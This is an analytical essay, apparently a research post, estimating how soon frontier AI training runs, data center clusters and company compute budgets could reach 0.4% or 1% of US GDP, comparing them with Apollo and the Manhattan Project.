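The trend that worried Carey had already broken by 2020. Lohn and Musser calculated that, if it had held, the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would have used about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days of computation (one petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second). GPT-3 used 3,640. In Epoch AI's 2023 estimates, AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, remained the most expensive model for about four years, until a language model from Nvidia and Microsoft cost slightly more. Neither of Carey's limits can explain why growth stalled, because the largest runs cost only a few million dollars at companies with research budgets in the billions.

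The slowdown in cost growth more likely had practical causes. Lohn and Musser list cost, a limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of moving data between thousands of processors. Companies also had little evidence that a much larger model would recover its cost. Costs started rising quickly again when language models began to attract paying customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of final training runs for leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

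Growth since GPT-4 has been a little slower than that, at about twofold a year, but the largest run still costs only about an eight-hundredth of 1% of American GDP. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, one speaker expected growth in training computation to fall below fivefold a year because data centers take so long to build. The speaker added that OpenAI could keep up the old pace if it used all of Stargate, its largest data center project, for one very long run.

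Developers have instead kept most of their research computing for work outside the final run. Denain and Wu point out that this work includes generating synthetic data and training models that companies never release. Total budgets have kept growing faster than the record for a single run. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

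## What the ceiling would allow for AI training runs

A ceiling of 1% of American GDP would currently let one project spend about $330 billion a year. Apollo's peak share of roughly 0.4% would allow about $130 billion. The most expensive training run so far cost less than 1/300 of the $130 billion, counting only the computing time it used. The fraction is much higher if the cost of a run includes the whole machine, since the largest machines now under construction already cost about a third of the $130 billion.

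These amounts assume a GDP of $33 trillion a year. Trade figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) show a deficit of $190.7 billion in one quarter of late 2025, equal to 2.4% of that quarter's GDP, which implies an annual GDP of about $31.8 trillion. GDP in current dollars has since grown at around 6% a year, including 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

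### Runs from $1 billion to $1 trillion

The table compares runs of different costs with the 0.4% and 1% marks, first with all the money spent in one year and then with it spread evenly over three. It holds GDP constant.

| Cost of the run | Share of GDP in one year | Marks reached | Share per year over three years | Marks reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.003% | None | 0.001% | None |
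| $10 billion | 0.03% | None | 0.01% | None |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | None | 0.1% | None |
| $300 billion | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% | None |
| $1 trillion | 3% | Both | 1% | Both, the higher one only just |

A developer could spend $100 billion on one run in a single year and still take a smaller share of national income than Apollo did. A $300 billion run would take more than twice Apollo's share if the developer paid for it in one year, but less than Apollo's share each year if the developer spread the cost evenly over three years.

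Uneven spending would raise the peak, though. If half of the $300 billion were spent in the busiest year, that year's share would be over 0.4%. A $1 trillion project with the same pattern would peak at more than 1.4%, even after allowing for GDP growth.

### What the largest runs cost now

Based on Poleg's chart, the most expensive training run cost an estimated $400 million in 2023 prices, or about 0.001% of GDP. This is an amortized cost that includes energy. The data cover only some models, so the true maximum could be higher.

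The estimated cost of a training run also depends on the accounting method. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubles the cost. Rental prices include the cloud company's margin, and many developers train on hardware they own.

Many leading models cost much less than the record. Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that later models would be much bigger.

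In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had usually been too high. The figure includes the reinforcement learning done after the initial training on text, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

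A formula that Denain and Wu used for other companies gives a rough price for 10²⁶ operations:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip's operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume a chip capable of 989 trillion operations per second, training that achieves 15% to 35% of that speed, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 80 million chip-hours and cost $120 million under the most favorable assumptions, or 187 million chip-hours and $560 million under the least favorable.

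Newer chips should make the same run cheaper, but rental prices have risen by about 30% this year. Reinforcement learning also has lower utilization than ordinary training, so a run that uses a lot of it could cost more than the formula's estimate. Still, most of this year's Claude models probably cost no more than a few hundred million dollars each.

Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so some runs could be larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's larger Fable model may have used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a run planned for January 2027 might use 1.5 × 10²⁷. By the formula above, the 2027 run would cost between $1.8 billion and $8.4 billion, which is under 0.03% of GDP even at the high end.

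Anthropic could already afford a much larger run than 10²⁶ operations, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why most Claude models stay below that level. It has rented xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Using all of it for 100 days would provide between 4 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ operations and, at the same rental prices, cost $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Anthropic spends close to $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure.

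A more likely reason is that the chips have other valuable uses. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them grows three- to fourfold. A chip that trains a model for 100 days can't serve paying customers during that time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credits recent gains largely to better algorithms and believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

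### Experiments and unreleased models

Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with all research computing at three companies, using stock market filings for the two Chinese ones:

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

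The ratios are uncertain, especially MiniMax's. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12%, but that is probably too low because the total would still include experiments for those models.

If the ceiling applied to all the computing behind a model, it would leave much less for the final run. A company that spent $330 billion on research computing and split it the way OpenAI did in 2024 would have about $32 billion for final runs. With MiniMax's ratio, it would have $75 billion.

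Apollo's budget is closer to this broader measure. Besides the rockets and fuel for the Moon landings, it paid for test stands, uncrewed flights and spacecraft that never went to the Moon. But a company's annual research budget is too broad for a single model, because it covers several models and some work that leads to none. The right figure for one model is somewhere between the cost of the final run and the whole research budget.

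Salaries would add to the cost. In a closer study of four models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, counting the final run and the experiments before it.

### A run on a $41 billion campus

At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a one-gigawatt data center campus costs $41 billion, of which about two-thirds, or $28 billion, is computing equipment. Suppose a developer uses the whole campus for a 100-day training run and the equipment lasts four years:

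$28 billion × 100 days ÷ 1,461 days ≈ $1.9 billion

The run uses up about 7% of the equipment's life. If the remaining $13 billion of buildings and power infrastructure lasts 20 years, the run's share of that is about $0.2 billion. Epoch AI puts operating costs for a data center of this size at $0.9 billion a year, which adds about another $0.2 billion. The full cost of the run is then roughly $2.3 billion.

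The cluster costs about 21 times as much as the equipment the run uses up, so training runs would reach a ceiling on cluster cost much sooner than a ceiling on amortized cost. The next table uses the same prices and 100-day run, and counts only equipment in the amortized cost.

| Mark | Cluster at this price | Amortized cost of a run on it | Cluster needed for the run itself to cost this much |
|---|---|---|---|
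| 0.4% of GDP ($132 billion) | 3.2 gigawatts | $6 billion | $2.8 trillion, 69 gigawatts |
| 1% of GDP ($330 billion) | 8 gigawatts | $15 billion | $7.1 trillion, 172 gigawatts |

A training run whose amortized cost reached even the lower mark would need more data center capacity than the 57 gigawatts the whole United States now has. The cluster would cost over 8% of GDP. Power, chips or financing would run out first, so a ceiling on amortized cost would have no practical effect for a long time.

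A longer run would narrow the gap. If the developer trained one model on the campus for a full year, the run would use up a quarter of the equipment's life, worth $7 billion. But the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

### Which cost matches Apollo

The historical shares count the full cost of buildings and equipment at the time the government paid for them or signed the contracts. Apollo's accounts include the full cost of its launch pads, although the space shuttle later used them. The Manhattan Project's peak likewise includes the full cost of factories that kept producing bomb material after the war. Cluster cost is therefore the closer match to both records.

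If AI projects are measured by amortized cost, the older projects should be too. Suppose the Manhattan Project's factories lasted 20 years, and plant made up 73% of spending in fiscal year 1945, as it did over the whole project. The project's amortized cost that year would have been about $300 million, or 0.14% of GDP instead of 0.39%. The same share of GDP today would be about $45 billion, and a 100-day run with that amortized cost would still need a cluster worth nearly $1 trillion.

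Amortized cost is the better measure of the economic resources one model uses, because after a 100-day training run the campus can train another model or serve customers for the rest of its useful life. Apollo's rockets, by contrast, could fly only once and had no other customers.

The difference also depends on who owns the cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so a cloud company and its lenders usually pay the upfront cost. They can spend more than anyone would pay for a single model because they expect other customers later. But if a cluster is so large that only one developer could use it, the cloud company and its lenders are relying on that developer's success, and the cluster's full price is the fairer comparison with Apollo.

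### Campuses, Stargate and company commitments

Someone could also call something broader than a whole campus an AI "project". The broader candidates take a larger share of GDP but fit the definition of a single project less well.

| Candidate | Cost | Time assumed | Average share of GDP | One authority and one goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt campus | $41 billion | 1 year | 0.12% | Mostly |
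| OpenAI's computing in 2026 | $50 billion | 1 year | 0.15% | One company, several goals |
| Stargate | $500 billion | 4 years | 0.38% | Partly |
| New data centers for OpenAI, 2026–2027 | $410 billion | 2 years | About 0.6% | One user, many owners |
| Anthropic's commitments | $895 billion | 5 years | 0.54% | No |
| Anthropic's commitments | $895 billion | 10 years | 0.27% | No |

OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, an average of $125 billion a year. If 40% of the money were spent in the busiest year, spending would peak at 0.6% of GDP, close to Apollo's share. Stargate has a common name and a main user, but it consists of separate sites with different owners and lenders, who can finish one and cancel the next. This makes it more like a small investment boom than a single project such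 as Apollo.

OpenAI's plans for its total capacity are larger still. Epoch AI reports that the company had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, other companies would have to build about 10 gigawatts for it in two years. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $410 billion, a larger annual share of GDP than Apollo took. Much of this capacity would serve OpenAI's customers instead of training its models.

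Anthropic disclosed $895 billion of commitments in a November 2026 securities filing, and Fortune reported that they were mostly for computing and infrastructure. They equal 2.7% of one year's GDP, but this doesn't show that a single company has already broken the rule, because the figure is cumulative and most of the money has yet to be paid. The commitments are more like the budget authority that Congress grants at the start of a long project than the project's annual spending.

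Spending could still be very high in a single year if it grew quickly. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, according to Josh You's analysis *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). If that spending doubled every year, the company would use up the $895 billion in the fourth year. It would spend $320 billion in the third year alone, more than 0.8% of that year's GDP.

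Adding up company commitments also risks double counting. Part of what Anthropic pays a cloud company covers chips that the cloud company has bought, so adding those payments to the cloud company's capital expenditure would count the chips twice.

No single AI project in these figures has exceeded 0.4% of GDP so far. Spending for one developer may pass that level within two years, but it will probably be spread across many sites and purposes, as NASA's whole budget was.

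### When spending would reach each mark

Since the marks rise with GDP, the time left depends on how much faster spending grows than the economy:

Years left = log(mark ÷ current cost) ÷ log(spending growth ÷ GDP growth)

Growth here means the number an amount is multiplied by each year, so doubling is 2 and 5% growth is 1.05. The table assumes that GDP grows 5% a year in current dollars, slightly below the recent rate. The cost of the final training run starts at $400 million in July 2026, and a company's annual computing bill starts at $50 billion, which was OpenAI's bill in mid-2026.

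The projection for the largest cluster starts from $41 billion at the end of 2026, assuming a size of one gigawatt. That size is reasonable because xAI was planning to expand its Colossus 2 site to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. This would need about 1.6 gigawatts at the average efficiency of OpenAI's data centers in 2025, but newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity.

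| Annual growth in spending | Final run reaches 0.4%, then 1% | Largest cluster reaches 0.4%, then 1% | One company's computing reaches 0.4%, then 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2045, 2049 | 2030, 2034 | 2029, 2032 |
| Twofold | 2035, 2036 | 2028, 2030 | 2028, 2029 |
| 2.4-fold | 2033, 2034 | 2028, 2029 | 2027, 2028 |
| Fourfold | 2030, 2031 | 2027, 2028 | 2027, 2027 |

The 1.4-fold rate is Cotra's assumption, twofold is the trend since GPT-4 in the largest run, and 2.4-fold is the longer trend for leading models. At twofold growth, a single run would reach 1% of GDP about six years after the cluster does. The gap is this large partly because the current record run is small. Its amortized cost equals only about three weeks of the one-gigawatt campus.

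The recent trend for clusters is close to the 2.4-fold row. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the cost of the largest site has probably grown about 2.5-fold a year.

These dates for clusters are more likely to be too early than too late. Building a site usually takes more than a year, so its full price overstates the share of national income spent on it in the peak year. If the owner spread the cost evenly over two years, the cluster would have to be twice as expensive to reach the same peak-year share, which adds about a year if costs double annually. Long lead times could also slow the trend as sites get larger.

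The last column is the least speculative, because companies have already made plans for the next few years. OpenAI's computing bill has been tripling. If it kept tripling each year from $50 billion, it would reach $150 billion in 2027 (just over 0.4% of GDP) and $450 billion in 2028 (about 1.2%). But the bill includes the cost of serving customers, which revenue can pay for.

Faster economic growth would delay the dates only slightly. If spending on the final run doubled each year while GDP grew by 10% instead of 5%, the run would reach 1% of GDP about ten months later. Even GDP growth of 20% a year, far beyond anything in American peacetime history, would delay it by less than three years. For the largest cluster, growing 2.4-fold a year, GDP growth of 10% would cause a delay of only about two months.

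Cheaper computation delays the date when the largest run costs 1% of GDP only if developers respond by spending less. Suppose they want to increase the operations in the largest run fourfold every year. If prices never fell, the run would reach 1% of GDP in 2031. If each dollar bought 30% more operations every year, spending would have to grow only about 3.1-fold a year, and the date would be 2032. With an annual improvement of 60%, it would be 2034. If developers instead increase their budgets at a fixed rate, cheaper computation gives them a larger run when they reach 1% but doesn't change the date.

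### Progress after spending slows

If a ceiling did hold, spending on the largest projects would keep growing, but no faster than the economy. With GDP rising 5% a year and chips improving 30% a year, the computation a developer could afford would grow by 37% a year instead of quadrupling.

Better algorithms would add to that. The review of Cotra's forecasts put recent gains in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated about sixfold. Multiplying computation by algorithmic efficiency gives effective computation, a rough measure of the resources behind a model's abilities.

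| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective computation with fourfold growth in computation | After computation slows to 37% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 12-fold (3.6 doublings a year) | 4-fold (2 doublings a year) |
| Sixfold | 24-fold (4.6 doublings a year) | 8-fold (3 doublings a year) |

Progress by this measure would slow by a third to just under half. That fits the rough estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. Kaplan also considers algorithmic progress the main source of recent gains.

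Claude models give some direct evidence that abilities can improve without better pretraining, the first stage of learning from text. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning can explain such gains, but it also needs computation, so the example doesn't show that the gains would continue on a fixed budget.

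Algorithmic progress might also slow if training runs stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that some techniques help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Developers gain from such techniques partly because their runs keep growing. Davidson expects the effect to be small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

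Experiments need computing as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With the same labor, four times as much research computing makes progress about 87% faster, while 37% more makes it only 15% faster. The ceiling's effect therefore depends heavily on what it limits. A limit on the final training run would let a company put the rest of its money into experiments, but a limit on the company's whole computing budget would slow the experiments too.

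The stock of computing would also keep growing for some time after annual spending levelled off, because companies would add new chips to those they already had. Suppose spending had been rising 70% a year, the recent rate for hyperscalers, and then stayed flat while chips kept improving by 30% a year. If no old chips were retired, total computing power would still grow by about 71% in the first year and 54% in the second. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" if leading developers' computing grows more slowly from around 2029.

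### Whether governments would take over

A government could keep a project growing after private investors had stopped, but spending 1% of GDP on it would strain the federal budget. That is about $330 billion a year, or about 4.7% of current federal outlays, well above Apollo's peak of 2.7%. Apollo's peak share would now provide about $190 billion a year, a little under 0.6% of GDP. Congress would probably spend more than that only in response to a threat at least as serious as the one that prompted Apollo.

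Companies may not need the government's money. Anthropic's annualized revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*), though its accounting method produces a higher figure than OpenAI's would for the same sales. If that revenue tripled every year, it would pass $330 billion in about 18 months. Anthropic would still have to pay for staff and for serving customers, but it could borrow against its growth and might itself finance a project costing 1% of GDP.

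The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep tripling every year for long. At that rate, You and Bye calculate, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. If growth slowed sharply before clusters reached $330 billion, investors would probably refuse to finance clusters of that size, whatever share of GDP they took. A government would then have to decide whether to fund a larger model that investors had judged not worth the cost.
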